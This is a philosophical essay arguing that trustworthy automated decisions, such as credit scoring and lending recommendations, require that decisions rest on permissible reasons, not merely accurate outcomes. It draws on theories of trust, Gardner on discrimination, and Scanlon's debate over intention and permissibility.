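# Acting for permissible reasons as a condition of trustworthy automated decisions

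## Trust, reliance and automated decisions

Banks use software to help decide who gets a loan, employers use it to rank job applicants, and some courts give judges a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant will offend again. A decision system is software whose output settles or strongly shapes how a person is treated, and that person is the decision-subject. Much of the discussion of these systems is about how often they err and whether their errors fall more heavily on some groups than on others. Moral philosophers also ask about the grounds for a decision. A judge who reaches the correct verdict because she dislikes the defendant's accent has still done something wrong, and anyone who learns of it has reason not to trust her with the next case. Philosophers disagree about whether anything similar is true of software, and about whether software can have grounds at all.

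### Trust and reliance

To rely on something is to act on the supposition that it will perform. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) takes this definition from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg. The definition covers seat belts and heating systems as well as people. Reliance does not require certainty, so a commuter who plans her morning around a train relies on it even if she half expects it to be late. Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, and most of their disagreement is about what that factor is.

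The usual starting point is a remark in Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986): "The trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed." Her example is Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down. Reliance can also outlast trust. After someone has poisoned food on a shop's shelves, people may have no choice but to go on buying there. They can count on new security guards to frighten off poisoners, or on the shopkeeper's concern for his profits, but they are no longer confident that others wish them no harm.

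Baier thinks the extra factor is reliance on the other person's goodwill. Rival accounts replace goodwill with something else, and some don't appeal to motives. The reaction she describes is easier to accept than any one explanation of it, though it may have exceptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes parents who lend a teenager the car, believing that he may well abuse their trust but hoping to make him more responsible over time. If he dented the door, these parents would be disappointed but would hardly feel betrayed.

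A loan applicant who is refused because of a typing error can reasonably be annoyed and ask the bank to correct the file. An applicant has a different kind of complaint if she discovers that the bank based its decision on her ethnicity, even if it would have refused her anyway.

### Trustworthiness, evidence, and whose trust is at stake

Trust is an attitude, and trustworthiness is the property that makes it fitting. A person can be trustworthy without anyone trusting her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls trust justified when it is rational, for instance because good evidence supports it, and well-grounded when its object is trustworthy. Suppose a competent auditor examines a credit model and misses a serious fault. An applicant who trusts the model because of the audit has justified trust in something untrustworthy.

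In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) make a similar distinction between trustworthiness and the evidence for it. They grant that actual trustworthiness ultimately matters, but they study the evidence because people have nothing else to go on. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) sets a stricter standard, under which trust in an AI system is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness caused it. By that standard, trusting a system because of its pleasant voice is unwarranted, even if the system happens to be trustworthy.

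Surveys of how far people trust AI therefore do not establish whether the systems deserve that trust. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a review of the psychological research, distinguishes actual from perceived trustworthiness, and both from the attitude of trust and from behaviour such as following advice. These do not always match in practice. The evidence is mixed on whether making a system easier to interpret raises people's trust in it. In one cross-cultural preprint that the review cites, participants reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements about equally in response to advice from either.

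Who is trusting the model also matters. A loan officer who consults a credit model wants scores that predict repayment, so a model that uses any correlation in its data might satisfy the officer completely. The applicant does not operate the model and may not know that it exists, yet she bears the consequences of its scores.

Policy documents on AI have mostly focused on the trust of people other than the applicant. Reinhardt (2022), in *Trust and trustworthiness in AI ethics*, read roughly 100 sets of AI guidelines and found that companies, business associations and many other bodies tended to emphasise the trust of clients, customers and users. Some guidelines addressed the public as a whole, but only a few mentioned citizens or individuals irrespective of their role. Philosophers have begun to consider the decision-subject separately. Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability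 in AI Ethics*, argues that explicable algorithms serve both the warranted trust of "decision-recipients" and the autonomy of decision-makers. Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023), in *What we owe to decision-subjects*, argue that decision-makers owe duties of consideration to the people they judge, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. They think this weighs heavily against opaque systems.

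The applicant is also badly placed to check the reasons for the decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Public Trust* (Santa Clara Magazine, 2017) argues that the maxim "trust, but verify" is of little use to an ordinary person who cannot learn how the algorithm ran or which factors led to the result in her case.

### How a decision system reaches an answer

Older decision software followed rules written by people, such as refusing anyone whose debts exceed a set share of income. Most of the systems now in dispute are learned from records of past applicants, which list each person's inputs (income, debts, years in the present job, address) and whether they repaid. A fitting procedure produces the model by adjusting the numbers in a formula until its output matches the recorded outcomes as closely as possible.

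For a new applicant, the model takes the same inputs and returns a score, which the lender can often read as an estimated probability of repayment. To turn scores into decisions, the lender sets a threshold based on how much loss it will accept, then approves applicants who score above the threshold and refuses those below. Before using the model, the developers usually test it on past cases that they held back from the fitting and count how often it was right.

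Fitting a model to past outcomes gives weight to any input that improves the match, whether or not a conscientious loan officer would think it relevant. One such input might be postcode, which can carry information about ethnicity and so act as a proxy for it. Deleting the "ethnicity" column therefore need not remove ethnicity's influence on the model's answers. The usual test will not expose this, because it compares answers with outcomes without checking which inputs produced the answers. A reader can inspect the weights in a short formula, but doing so reveals very little in a model with millions of adjustable numbers.

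A lender could also give the task to a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, then train them further to follow instructions. The lender gives the model the applicant's file and a written lending policy, and asks for a recommendation. In the simplest arrangement, the lender states its criteria in words, and nobody trains the model on that lender's past loans. Anything in the file can affect the recommendation, including the applicant's name or writing style, and so can the wording of the request.

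A credit model returns a number, but a language model will also write a paragraph of reasons if asked, citing, for example, the applicant's debts. That paragraph is more output from the same process, and it may or may not report the considerations that produced the recommendation. This has to be checked, and fluent wording is no evidence either way.

People respond to an adviser's stated reasons and can tell them apart from its verdict. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), 121 people compared three AI advisers on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a close friend's birthday or prepare for a work presentation. One adviser recommended the option that the participant's measured values favoured but argued from the opposing value. Another argued from the participant's own value but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the participant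 on both. When asked which adviser they would consult, participants most often chose the one that shared their reasons but not their option (40% of choices, about ten percentage points more than the one that shared only their option). For new tasks, their preference shifted towards the adviser that matched on both. Participants chose no adviser 12% of the time when asked about consultation and 38% of the time when asked about letting an adviser act on their behalf.

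The study is about users, though, and the researchers had a language model write each justification to order. Its results concern how people respond to the reasons a system gives, not how they should judge the reasons on which it actually decides.

### Two models with the same answers

Suppose a lender tests two credit models on the same set of past applications, and they give the same answer in every case. Model A scores applicants by their debts, giving lower scores to those who owe more. Model B scores them by postcode, which in this city indicates ethnicity. The answers match because the heavily indebted people in the test set happened to live in the districts that Model B marks down. An applicant who learns this might ask whether she has equally good reason to trust both models.

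One quick reason to say no is that the pattern in the test set may not last. If someone with few debts moves into a marked-down district, Model B will refuse her where Model A would not. But this objection is about reliability, in which the lender and the applicant have the same interest. Someone who thinks trustworthiness is just reliability can accept it.

If the pattern always holds and the two models agree about every applicant, their records are identical. If the applicant still has less reason to trust Model B, the difference must lie in what each model bases its decisions on.

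Among people, such differences do seem to matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff reasonably well because he wants to keep them around for his sexual daydreams. He may be perfectly reliable, but his reason for treating them well makes him untrustworthy, and the women would say so if they knew it. It is much less clear how far the example applies to software. Model B has a weight attached to an input where the employer has a desire, and somebody could reasonably hold that the example applies only where there is a desire.

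The example illustrates the permissible-reasons condition, which says that a decision-maker is trustworthy only if it makes its decisions for permissible reasons. A person's role permits some considerations and excludes others, even when the excluded ones predict the outcome. For a lender, ethnicity is an excluded reason. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a loan officer who decides for permissible reasons but is bad at arithmetic does not deserve much trust.

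As worded here, the condition combines several authors' views. Von Eschenbach, writing in 2021 on why many people distrust opaque systems, holds that in a moral context how and why something is done matters as much as reliability. Purves, Sturm and Madock come closer to the condition in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* (2024), where they argue that a trustworthy AI system is competent at its task, is "responsive to the morally salient facts" of its setting, and gives public evidence of both. They limit the account to what they call qualification problems, such as loan applications, in which someone must decide whether an individual qualifies for a beneficial or harmful treatment.

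On Purves and colleagues' account, the model also may not be the right thing to assess. They treat an AI system as part of the institution around it and base their account of its trustworthiness on that of institutions, so the applicant's question is at least partly about the bank, which chose Model B and could have examined it.

An opponent of the condition can reply that if the applicant's debts justify refusing her, the bank can defend the refusal by citing those debts, whichever model it used. The defender of the condition has to explain why a good reason must actually have led to the decision, rather than merely being available to justify it.

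### "Trustworthy AI" in policy

The dispute matters in practice because governments have adopted the language of trust. In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which Reinhardt credits with bringing trust to the centre of debates in AI ethics. The group wanted systems to be lawful, ethical and robust, and Everett and colleagues report that it called trustworthiness a prerequisite for people and societies to develop and use AI. The guidelines inspired the Commission's 2021 proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act. The Act became law in 2024, and its first article includes the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among its purposes.

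Zanotti and colleagues quote Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher and member of the group, who called the guiding idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", arguing that only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy.

Others object mainly to how guidelines define trustworthiness. Reinhardt found that many documents tie it to transparency and others to safety, privacy, accountability or even economic growth, and that no single principle is common to all of them. She warns that the word is becoming a label for everything people think good. Purves and colleagues complain that those who draw up such lists of criteria have not explained why meeting them would make a system worthy of trust.

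The permissible-reasons condition would supply part of an explanation, and it would change what an inspector has to ask for. The lender's two models give identical answers, so they have the same accuracy and the same error rates for every ethnic group. An inspector limited to results must therefore pass both or fail both. If the condition is true, she cannot call either model trustworthy until she knows what it bases its decisions on. If the condition is false, she may still want to know this to predict how the models will treat applicants unlike those in the test, but a large enough body of results might serve her just as well.

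## What it is to act for a permissible reason

### Three kinds of reason

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an action, whether or not anyone acts on it. A motivating reason is a consideration that someone acted on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates the difference with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason to introduce it. If she introduces it for that reason, it is also her motivating reason. A corrupt minister might introduce the same tax because it will benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company. The tax would reduce obesity just as much, but that would not be why she introduced it.

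Some facts explain an action without favouring it or entering the agent's thinking. Desdemona's supposed infidelity moves Othello to kill her. She has in fact been faithful, so nothing favours the killing, even if infidelity could favour one. The fact that Othello believes Iago's story explains the killing, but he isn't thinking about his own beliefs when he decides. Similarly, a loan officer's tiredness may explain why she refused a borderline applicant, although she never treated it as counting against him.

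People can also be wrong about what moved them. An officer may sincerely say that she refused an applicant because of his debts when the deciding factor was his accent. The permissible-reasons condition is therefore best stated in terms of operative reasons, the considerations that actually produced the decision, whatever the decision-maker believes or says about them. The term also leaves open whether software can have motivating reasons.

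### Acting for a reason and acting in accordance with it

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges an inexperienced customer the same fair price he charges everyone else. Honesty requires the fair price, but the shopkeeper charges it because a reputation for overcharging would be bad for business. He acts in accordance with the moral reason without acting for it, though his accounts would look the same if he had acted for it.

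A reason can cause a person to do something without being the reason for which they do it. Donald Davidson, a leading defender of the view that reasons are causes, showed this with the example of a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His wish caused him to let go, and it would have made sense of his letting go, but he did not let go for that reason, because he never chose to let go. The philosopher Bill Brewer uses the case to argue that acting for a reason requires more than having the reason and being caused by it to act. Philosophers still disagree about what else is required.

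Suppose the size of an applicant's debts alarms a loan officer so much that she presses the wrong key and refuses him by accident. His debts are not her reason for refusing him, even though they caused the refusal and are good grounds for it.

In *Discrimination*, the legal philosopher John Gardner distinguishes justifiable actions from justified ones. An action is justifiable if at least one reason for it survives the reasons against it. It is justified only if the agent acted for such a surviving reason, and not for any defeated reason. Gardner's example is a woman who stabs her former spouse out of hatred, without realising that he was approaching to kill her. His attack made the stabbing justifiable but did not justify it, because she was not acting in self-defence. Similarly, an employer who rejects an applicant because she has impaired mobility is not justified by the fact that she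 was also less qualified. The opponent's reply that a bank can defend a refusal by citing the applicant's debts, whichever model it used, therefore shows at most that the refusal was justifiable.

### What makes a reason permissible

For a decision-maker in a given role, a permissible reason is a consideration that is relevant to the decision and that the role does not exclude. A consideration is relevant if, were it true, it would count for or against the decision, given what the role is for. For a lender, an applicant's debts are a permissible reason. Her star sign is not, because it is irrelevant, and neither is her ethnicity, because the role excludes it.

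Acting for a permissible reason is a weaker condition than acting for the *right* reason. On one prominent view of moral worth, a person deserves credit for doing what she ought to do only if she acted for the reasons that make the action right. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who runs into a burning house to save a child but does it for praise and reward. On this view, neither that rescuer nor Kant's shopkeeper earns moral credit. But profit is a permissible reason for a shopkeeper to set his prices as he does, so he satisfies the weaker condition. A loan officer can also satisfy it without caring about her applicants.

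A permissible reason does not have to be the best one available. An officer who refuses an applicant for his unstable work history has decided for a permissible reason, even if his debts were a stronger one. A permissible reason also does not have to be sufficient. One late payment five years ago is relevant to a lender, but it would seldom justify a refusal by itself. An officer who refused people on that basis would be a bad lender because she misjudged how much weight a permissible reason should have.

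### Roles and excluded reasons

A woman may lend a friend money because she is fond of him, but if she is also a loan officer, she may not approve his application for that reason. Her affection is the same in both cases, but her role as loan officer forbids her to base the decision on it. Similarly, the benefit to her husband's company is not a reason for the corrupt minister to introduce the tax *as* finance minister. Self-interest is harmless in the shopkeeper, but not in every case. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely to win good publicity. No one with power over prisoners should decide whom to torture on that basis, even when it leads to the right decision.

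The philosopher Joseph Raz explained how a consideration can be excluded from a decision without being outweighed. He introduced the notion of an exclusionary reason, which Moore's *Requiem for a Concept* places at the centre of Raz's thought. Heuer (2023), in *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons*, explains that such a reason is "second-order", meaning that it counts against acting on certain other reasons. On Raz's view, some obligations combine an ordinary reason to do something with an exclusionary reason not to act on certain competing reasons. A loan officer's duty to assess applicants on their finances would be an obligation of this sort. It gives her a reason to look at their debts and a reason not to act on her likes and dislikes, however strong these are.

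Some philosophers reject second-order reasons because they think people cannot choose which of their reasons to act on. The permissible-reasons condition does not depend on that kind of self-control. For example, a bank can remove names and photographs from its files so that its officers don't have to resist being influenced by them.

Gardner uses exclusion to explain why discrimination can be wrong even when the discriminator has made no mistake about the facts. He describes an employer with two excellent candidates, a man and a woman. Official statistics show that women at her career stage are more likely than men to take an extended break within three years, which would be expensive for the firm. The employer gives this very little weight, but it decides the matter because the candidates are otherwise equal. Gardner also describes a gym owner who turns foreigners away because his bigoted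 customers would otherwise leave and the gym would close. He does not share their prejudice. Both men have valid reasons, in the sense that the considerations do favour what they did.

On Gardner's account, people who count sex or nationality in a decision act wrongly if they have a duty not to, regardless of how much it would otherwise weigh. Such a duty is meant to break a cycle in which widespread discrimination gives even unprejudiced people reasons to discriminate. He concludes that which reasons to exclude is largely a social and legal choice, and so may differ between societies. Nobody can therefore find the excluded reasons by studying a lender's records, because evidence that ethnicity predicts repayment in a particular city does not establish whether a lender may use it.

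The law treats reasons and effects separately. In American law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex. Disparate impact means applying a neutral requirement that falls more heavily on a protected group, without adequate justification. British law calls these direct and indirect discrimination, and Gardner traces the second idea to the US Supreme Court's decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Suppose an employer hires only people over six feet tall. When he rejects a woman under this rule, his reason is her height, and he need not consider her sex. The rule may still be indirect sex discrimination, because far fewer women than men can meet it.

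The permissible-reasons condition is closer to the rule on disparate treatment than to the rule on disparate impact. If height had some slight bearing on the job, the employer could satisfy the condition and still break the law on disparate impact, because the benefit of the height requirement would not justify the burden on women. Satisfying the rule on disparate treatment does not depend on good intentions. Gardner reports that the British courts settled early on that someone can discriminate without intending to, or even having the concept of discrimination. It is enough that the protected characteristic was the reason for the treatment.

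### What a coin toss leaves out

The condition has a negative form, that no excluded reason influences the decision, and a positive form, that some permissible reason does. A loan officer who decides each application by tossing a coin satisfies the negative form, because the coin carries no information about anyone's ethnicity or accent. She fails the positive form, because the applicants' finances don't influence her decisions. An officer who refuses an applicant for both his debts and his ethnicity satisfies the positive form but fails the negative one. Neither form implies the other, and a decision-maker must satisfy both to act for permissible reasons.

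Someone who accepts only the negative form can still call the lender who tosses coins incompetent, but cannot say that her decisions rest on the wrong kind of ground. Whether loan applicants, or defendants whose judge tossed coins, could complain of more than incompetence depends on what decision-makers owe the people they judge.

Random choice is sometimes reasonable. If two applicants are equally qualified and the bank has money for only one, an officer might toss a coin because that is a fair way to choose between equals. She then has a permissible reason for using the coin, although she has none for preferring the applicant who wins. The positive form should count reasons for adopting a procedure as well as reasons that favour a particular result, because otherwise it would rule out fair lotteries.

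### Whether an agent's reasons make an act wrong

Many people believe that an agent's intentions can make an otherwise permissible act wrong. T. M. Scanlon sets out cases that seem to support this view in his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*. In the first, a hospital has enough of a drug to save either five patients or one who is more seriously ill. It may permissibly give the drug to the five. In the second, the five need organ transplants, and the hospital could save them by withholding the drug from the one, letting him die and using his organs. Almost everyone thinks this would be wrong. In both cases the hospital withholds the drug from the one patient, he dies and the five live. The obvious difference is that in the second case the hospital intends his death.

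Judith Jarvis Thomson argued against this explanation with the case of a dying patient in great pain. The only drug that will relieve the pain will also kill him, and he wants to take it. Thomson thinks it absurd that the doctor's permission to give the drug should depend on whether she aims at his death or merely foresees it. A doctor who dislikes the patient and enjoys the thought of being rid of him has a serious moral fault, but the patient should not have to wait in pain until a doctor with better intentions comes on duty. Thomson thinks people confuse whether an act is permissible with whether it shows the agent to be a bad person.

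Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, built a general account on this distinction. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, explains that the deliberative question is whether an agent may do something, and the critical question is whether she took the proper considerations into account in deciding to do it. If someone breaks a promise for money, the act is normally wrong because it breaks the promise, while the greed is a fault in how he decided. Scanlon treats the transplant case the same way. The hospital has a duty to treat its patient, and other people's need for his organs does not create an exception to it, so withholding the drug is wrong whatever anyone intends.

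Scanlon does allow intentions an indirect role. Suppose someone tells a close friend about her strategy for an election, and the friend secretly plans to run for the same post. It would be wrong for the friend to let the conversation continue, since it rests on a false assumption about the friend's intentions. For Scanlon, the basic wrong is taking advantage of that mistake.

Lillehammer doubts that Scanlon can always separate what an agent does from why he does it. He imagines someone who truthfully tells your friends that you failed in a talent competition, just to humiliate you. The purpose is part of what makes this an act of humiliation, and anyone who understands that needs no deeper explanation of why it was wrong. In discussing discrimination, Scanlon emphasises that racial prejudice is widely shared and so shuts people out of important opportunities. Lillehammer responds that a single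 person who demands to see your papers because he enjoys his power over you may also wrong you, partly because of his reason.

Liao (2012), in *Intentions and Moral Permissibility*, argues that the cases offered by Thomson, Scanlon and Frances Kamm contain confounding factors that weaken them as evidence against the relevance of intention. Markoč (2016), by contrast, argues that intentions are never in themselves a reason why an act is permitted or forbidden. Thomson's example is persuasive partly because her patient has a strong claim to the drug, which the doctor's malice cannot cancel. Nobody has a comparable claim to the humiliating story, so much less weighs against the teller's purpose. Generalising from either example to a refused loan would be rash.

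### Why the condition does not depend on the outcome

If Scanlon is right, an officer who refuses an applicant out of bigotry may still act permissibly when her debts would have justified the refusal. But the officer has decided badly, and trustworthiness is a property of the officer. Lillehammer recalls Scanlon's example of a Mafioso who pays for his dinner one evening because he feels like showing off. Paying is permissible, and he owes the money, but the restaurant's owner would be unwise to trust him to pay later on the strength of it.

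If Scanlon's opponents are right, the officer's reason for the refusal may make the refusal itself wrong. The applicant would then have a further complaint, but the condition does not require it. A reason is permissible, in the sense defined here, if it is relevant to the role and nothing excludes it. Neither requirement depends on how an agent's reasons affect the permissibility of the act.

Scanlon argues that questions of permissibility apply only to alternatives an agent can choose between, and that people cannot simply choose what to see as a reason. Lillehammer objects that this would seem to rule out too much, since people also choose their means by judging what there is reason to do. Scanlon's argument is even weaker when applied to procedures than to people. Even if he is right about individuals, a bank writing a lending procedure can choose which considerations the procedure will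 use, and can ask in advance whether it is permissible to include postcode. This matters if, as Purves and colleagues argue, the right model for trustworthy AI is a trustworthy institution.

None of this proves that automated decisions must be made for permissible reasons to be trustworthy. That condition could be false even if the dispute about acts doesn't refute it, for instance if trustworthiness requires only reliability.

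### Mixed motives and false beliefs

People often have several reasons for doing something, and they do not always act on all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia's example is someone who vacuums early in the morning. She has no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. She might act on both reasons, or be aware of both and act only on the first. Likewise, a loan officer who dislikes an applicant's accent but refuses him solely because of his debts still acts for a permissible reason. She fails the condition if she refuses him partly because of his accent, even if his debts influenced her more.

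A natural test of whether an excluded consideration was a reason for a decision is whether the decision would have been different without it, but this test can miss a reason that played a part. Gardner says that asking whether someone would have been treated differently if he were white is nearly the same as asking whether his race was the reason. The answers can differ when an officer acts on two reasons, each strong enough to produce a refusal alone. If she refuses an applicant for both his ethnicity and his debts, she would still have refused him had either reason been absent, so the test detects neither.

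Mistaken beliefs raise a different problem. Suppose an officer refuses an applicant because her file lists an unpaid court judgment that in fact belongs to someone with the same name. Philosophers disagree about whether a falsehood can be a motivating reason or only an apparent one. The definition of a permissible reason avoids this dispute because it depends on whether the consideration would count against the applicant if it were true. An unpaid judgment would, so the officer has decided on a permissible ground. Her decision is still unjustified by Gardner's standard, even if her mistake was reasonable, though a reasonable mistake may excuse her. If the bank keeps making such errors, the applicant has reason to doubt its competence.

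The case is different if the false belief came from an excluded consideration. Gardner describes an employer who rejects a woman because he thinks she is more interested in her family than in the job. He thinks so because she is a woman and, he says, women are like that. Lack of interest in the job might be a permissible ground, but he inferred it from her sex, and Gardner regards this as a straightforward case of direct sex discrimination. The condition must therefore apply to the considerations from which a decision-maker infers her grounds, as well as to the grounds themselves. Correcting the generalisation would not remove the problem, since the employer who consulted official statistics had a true one and still counted the candidate's sex against her.

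## What trust in persons demands of their reasons

The permissible-reasons condition is a claim about trustworthiness, which philosophers have studied mostly in people. They largely agree that a trustworthy person must be competent at what others trust her to do and willing to do it, but they disagree about whether her reasons for being willing matter. If people's reasons never mattered, we would have little cause to expect a credit model's reasons to matter.

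Three cases can test what trust demands of a person's reasons. The first is a shopkeeper who, like Kant's, charges fair prices only because honesty is profitable. The second is an employer who treats the women on his staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions, a case that Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, takes from the philosopher Nancy Nyquist Potter. The third is a friend who promised Anna a lift to the airport and turns up only because she woke up wanting to drive.

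All three do what they should. According to Ryan, Potter holds that the women may consider the employer reliable but not trustworthy. If they know why he behaves well, he could disappoint them by stopping but could not betray them, because they never trusted him. Most of the other verdicts below are inferences from what each account requires, and its author may not have discussed the case.

### Whether low risk is enough

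On the least demanding accounts, to trust someone is to judge that there is little risk she won't do what one relies on her to do. She is trustworthy if she is willing to do it, whatever her reason. The shopkeeper counts as trustworthy as long as honesty is profitable, and the employer does as long as the courts enforce the law. The friend does not, but only because moods are unpredictable. Critics object that this leaves no difference between trust and reliance. Ryan, who denies that anyone can properly trust AI, thinks such accounts describe only reliance.

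Kelsall (2022), in *‘Trusting-to’ and ‘Trusting-as’*, presents cases in which a person seems to be reliable without being trustworthy. In one, Charlie keeps his promise not to reveal John's secret, but he dislikes John and only wants to curry favour with someone rich and well connected. If John found out, he would be hurt and reluctant to trust Charlie again.

A defender of the risk view can say that John's reluctance is ordinary prudence, since the secret is safe only while John has money. Kelsall's other example, which borrows characters from *Dracula*, blocks this reply. Renfield serves the Count out of fear and a desire for immortality, and nothing could defeat these motives. Van Helsing helps his friends out of loyalty, though in some very unlikely circumstances he might abandon them. Renfield is more reliable, but it seems wrong to call him more trustworthy. The comparison isn't entirely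 fair, because Renfield serves a murderer and Van Helsing opposes one, so some of the reluctance to call Renfield trustworthy may come from disapproval of what he does rather than why he does it.

### Self-interest, goodwill and virtue

Russell Hardin bases trustworthiness on a particular kind of self-interest. On his account, a trustworthy person has an interest in maintaining her relationship with the person who trusts her, and this leads her to "encapsulate" that person's interests in her own. The shopkeeper counts as trustworthy to his regular customers, because he wants them to come back. It is less clear that he counts as trustworthy to a tourist he will never see again, since his honesty towards her depends on what he hopes to earn from other people.

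The employer who fears the courts fails Hardin's condition if fear is his only motive, because that fear is not an interest in a relationship with the women. The employer who wants women around for his daydreams has such an interest, so he passes as long as he takes on enough of the women's other interests to keep them there, and they don't know about the daydreams. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this result against Hardin and concludes that his account seems to describe only reliability. Anna's friend fails, because her mood has nothing to do with keeping up the friendship.

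Baier requires goodwill towards the person who trusts or towards whatever that person has entrusted. On this view, people feel betrayed when they rely on someone's goodwill and find it missing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* adds that, for Baier, it is not enough for the other person to take care of things out of fear, begrudgingly or by accident. Relying on someone to behave selfishly is not trust either, however confident one is that they will. The shopkeeper and the employer both fail Baier's requirement, and so does the friend, unless her mood was a sudden burst of affection for Anna.

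In *The Difficult Choices of Trustworthy People*, Shemmer (2025) instead takes Baier to require no particular type of motive, as long as a person's motives for keeping trust are stronger than her motives for breaking it. On that reading, the shopkeeper and the employer could both meet Baier's requirement. Shemmer cites a later part of *Trust and Antitrust* than the pages others usually cite for the goodwill requirement.

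If Baier does require goodwill, her account faces two objections. Onora O'Neill points out that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill. This suggests that goodwill is unnecessary, at least where someone is doing a job. Goodwill also seems insufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* describes a sexist employer who cares about the women on his staff. He thinks difficult tasks would frustrate them, so he gives them easier ones, although they would welcome the harder work. They may recognise that he means well and still not trust him.

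One could answer O'Neill by widening "goodwill" to include conscientiousness. Karen Jones suggested something like this in 1996, when she held a version of the goodwill view. By 2012 she thought such a broad definition would make goodwill "a meaningless catchall" for any positive motive, and she had given up the view.

Potter treats full trustworthiness as a virtue. A fully trustworthy person takes care of what others entrust to her "as a matter of the sort of person he or she is", and she cares neither too much nor too little. Someone who would help a friend hide a murder cares too much about keeping trust. How she responds also depends on her relationship with the person trusting her and on the other virtues she has or ought to have, such as justice and compassion. All three test cases fail this standard. The shopkeeper would cheat if cheating paid, the employer would behave differently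 if the law changed, and Anna can't judge her friend's character from the friend's punctuality.

Jones objects that trustworthiness cannot be a virtue, because untrustworthiness would then be a vice, and nothing can require a person to show a vice. Two people may count on someone for incompatible things, and then she has to be untrustworthy to one of them. Potter could reply that such a person is untrustworthy only in a specific relationship and can still have a trustworthy character. The reply seems reasonable, but it means that such a character does not guarantee trustworthiness towards any given person.

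### Taking someone's reliance as a reason

On Jones's later account, a trustworthy person sees other people's reliance on her as a reason to do what they expect of her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jones requires her to find this reason compelling, but allows that she may ultimately act out of love, duty, goodwill or conscientiousness. Jones does exclude indifference and ill will, because someone who is indifferent to another person, or hates them, is unlikely to see that person's reliance as a reason to act.

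The shopkeeper is a borderline case. He knows his customers count on him to charge fairly, and he takes this into account because customers who discover they were overcharged will shop elsewhere. But their reliance matters to him only for its effect on sales. Since Jones excludes indifference, the shopkeeper probably fails. The employer fails more clearly, since he would behave the same way if the women expected the worst of him.

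The friend fails Jones's condition because her mood was her only reason for coming. Suppose instead that her mood was enough to get her out of bed that morning, but she would have come without it because Anna was counting on her. She would then seem to meet the condition, even though Anna's reliance made no difference that day. The condition therefore seems to depend partly on what would motivate a person in other circumstances.

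Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit develop this idea by treating trustworthiness as a capacity to respond to other people's dependence. In Kelsall's summary, the capacity is dependable if it operates in many situations and durable if it resists disruption. He gives the example of a man who can lift heavy weights almost anywhere but runs away if he sees a mouse, so his strength is dependable but not durable.

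Pettit had earlier proposed a less flattering explanation of why people respond to trust, in *The Cunning of Trust* (1995). Openly relying on someone shows that you think well of her. Most people want others to think well of them, so she has a motive to prove you right. This helps explain why it can be sensible to trust a stranger without evidence that she is virtuous. The employer has this motive if he wants the women's good opinion, but not if he fears only the courts. The shopkeeper also wants a good reputation, but he wants it for the sake of the money.

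The desire for esteem does not always lead people to perform their roles well. A loan officer who wants her applicants to think well of her may treat them carefully, but if she wants bigoted colleagues to think well of her, she has a motive to turn foreigners away.

### Accounts that set no requirement on motives

On Katherine Hawley's account, by contrast, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and will do it. The commitment may be implicit, unwelcome or part of a role. Hawley uses this idea to explain why some reliance is not trust. Her partner could come to rely on her to make dinner every night, but she has never committed herself to this and does not want it to be a matter of trust. If she stopped, he would have no reason to feel betrayed.

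Hawley writes that "it is enough to behave in accordance with one's commitment, regardless of motive". The shopkeeper keeps a commitment to charge fairly, and the employer keeps the commitments that go with his role. Anna's friend also kept her promise, so she was trustworthy in this respect on this occasion, but this does not settle whether she is a trustworthy person. Kelsall explains that, on Hawley's account, a trustworthy person must intend to keep her commitments, be competent to keep them, and be careful about which ones she takes on. Someone who keeps promises only when she is in the mood lacks that intention. The account therefore gives grounds for criticising her unreliability, but none for objecting to a reliable person with bad motives.

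Hawley acknowledges this difficulty but argues that accounts based on motives have problems too. For example, if trust were reliance on goodwill, distrust would seem to involve expecting ill will. But people often distrust someone merely because he is careless. Hawley can explain this by saying that they expect him not to meet a commitment.

Andrew Kirton offers an apparent counterexample to her own account. A navy veteran was struggling in the water after his ship sank, while the officers were relatively safe in lifeboats. He trusted his rescuers to ignore their commitment to save officers first. They saved the officers first, and he felt betrayed. If his feeling was appropriate, we can trust people to do something other than what they have committed to do.

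Others besides Hawley leave motives open. Margaret Urban Walker holds that trustworthy people do what others are entitled to expect of them, and her list of acceptable motives includes pride in one's role and "fear of penalties for poor performance". She would therefore not object to the employer's motive. Christoph Kelp and Mona Simion define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and they also require no special motive.

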